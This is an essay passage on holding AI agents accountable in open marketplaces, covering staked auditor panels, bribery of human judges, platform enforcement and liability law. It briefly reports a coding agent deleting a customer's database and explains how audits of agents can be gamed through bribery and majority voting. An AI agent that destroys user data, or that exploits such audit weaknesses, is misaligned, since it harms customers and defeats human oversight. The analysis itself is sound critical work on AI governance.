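TRUST, the system that Huang, Tan and colleagues propose, pays human auditors in a similar way. Anyone can become an auditor by putting down a stake. The system divides an AI's reasoning into small steps and sends each one to programs, language models or human experts, depending on its difficulty. A step passes if auditors with at least 66 per cent of the panel's stake approve it. A human auditor who agrees with the consensus earns 6 units. One who disagrees has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of losing 8 units, depending on how often they have agreed in the past.

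Huang and colleagues prove that honest auditors almost certainly make a profit and malicious ones almost certainly lose money. An honest expert who is wrong 30 per cent of the time gains at least this much per step on average:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3

But the calculation treats the consensus as the truth. If the consensus is wrong, the same expert agrees with it only 30 per cent of the time, and with the higher risk of a penalty the average becomes

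0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 8 = −1

Meanwhile, an auditor who always votes with the majority earns 6.

The penalty increases only the amount that the briber must promise in Buterin's scheme. An auditor who votes falsely against a truthful majority gives up 6 units and loses up to 4 on average, so the briber must promise slightly more than 10. If enough auditors accept, the briber again pays nothing. TRUST keeps votes secret until every auditor has committed to one, which prevents them from copying each other, but it then reveals the votes, so the briber can see whom to pay.

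Honest panels may also do worse than the paper says. In one of its examples, a panel of five human experts needs four correct votes. Honest experts are wrong 30 per cent of the time, and each panel member has a 10 per cent chance of being malicious. The paper puts the panel's chance of success at 84.7 per cent. But under these assumptions each member votes correctly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance that at least four do so is only

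5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

The proofs also assume that auditors make mistakes independently and that auditors running on language models are never malicious. Huang and colleagues suggest using different model families if errors are correlated. This may not help much, since models from different families also tend to make the same mistakes.

Auditing can still be useful when the auditors try to be right. In benchmark tests, 8.2 per cent of ungoverned agents' actions or tasks were harmful by the paper's measure, but only 0.4 per cent were under TRUST. The weak point is paying auditors for agreement. A market can rely less on agreement by mixing in cases with known answers and paying voters partly for their accuracy on those cases. TRUST includes such cases in its plan for a data-labelling market.

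### An enforcer the offender does not control

A correct verdict has no effect if the offender can block the penalty. Validators with enough votes can block a penalty until people outside the protocol intervene, and agents could do the same if they voted on each other's punishment. AgentCity leaves the decision to a panel of at least five humans, and no one may judge a case that involves their own agent.

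Each panel member puts down a stake. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the mission's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That is true only if the briber would gain less than the bribes cost. A cheat who could take $90,000 from a $100,000 mission would still make $10,000 after paying $80,000 in bribes. A competitor who profits outside the system might gain far more.

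A company that runs a marketplace can act faster than a panel. It can withhold payments, suspend accounts, and ask for a bank account or proof of business registration before it lets anyone in. Speed matters because an agent may complete thousands of transactions before a person checks any. Tomašev and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose that AI overseers monitor such markets continuously while humans decide the difficult cases.

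But everyone then has to trust the company. If it earns a commission on every sale, it may be reluctant to ban its busiest sellers. The most it can take from an offender is also limited to the money it holds and the value of the offender's account.

Courts can take an operator's other assets as well. An operator with $1 million in the bank does not need to lock up $376,000 for each task if its customers can sue it afterwards. This helps established businesses more than new ones. A company with no assets can neither post a deposit nor pay a court judgment, so a market might require it to buy insurance. The insurer would then have a reason to check the company's agents.

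Operators cannot easily escape liability by blaming the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in effect since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

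Lawmakers have also tried to make faults easier to prove. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, software counts as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect, much as the verifier in Hua and colleagues' scheme rules against a provider that fails to produce its records. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help the company whose supplier went bankrupt. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people bring product-liability claims against AI developers.

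Contracts often limit what businesses can recover when an AI agent causes damage. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A company that pays $200 a month could normally recover no more than $2,400, even if an agent deleted a database worth $50,000. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, the chief executive promised a refund as a gesture of goodwill.

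If several agents contributed to the damage, a court must also decide whose operator is responsible. TRUST includes a method that traces an error through the agents' messages to its source. It found the right source in 70 per cent of tests, compared with 54 to 63 per cent for standard methods. An operator could reasonably object to paying damages based on a method with this error rate.

A lawsuit also needs a defendant who can be found and can pay. In an open market, an agent's operator may be anonymous, live abroad or control the agent through a company with no money. A customer can then count on recovering only what the operator has locked up in advance.
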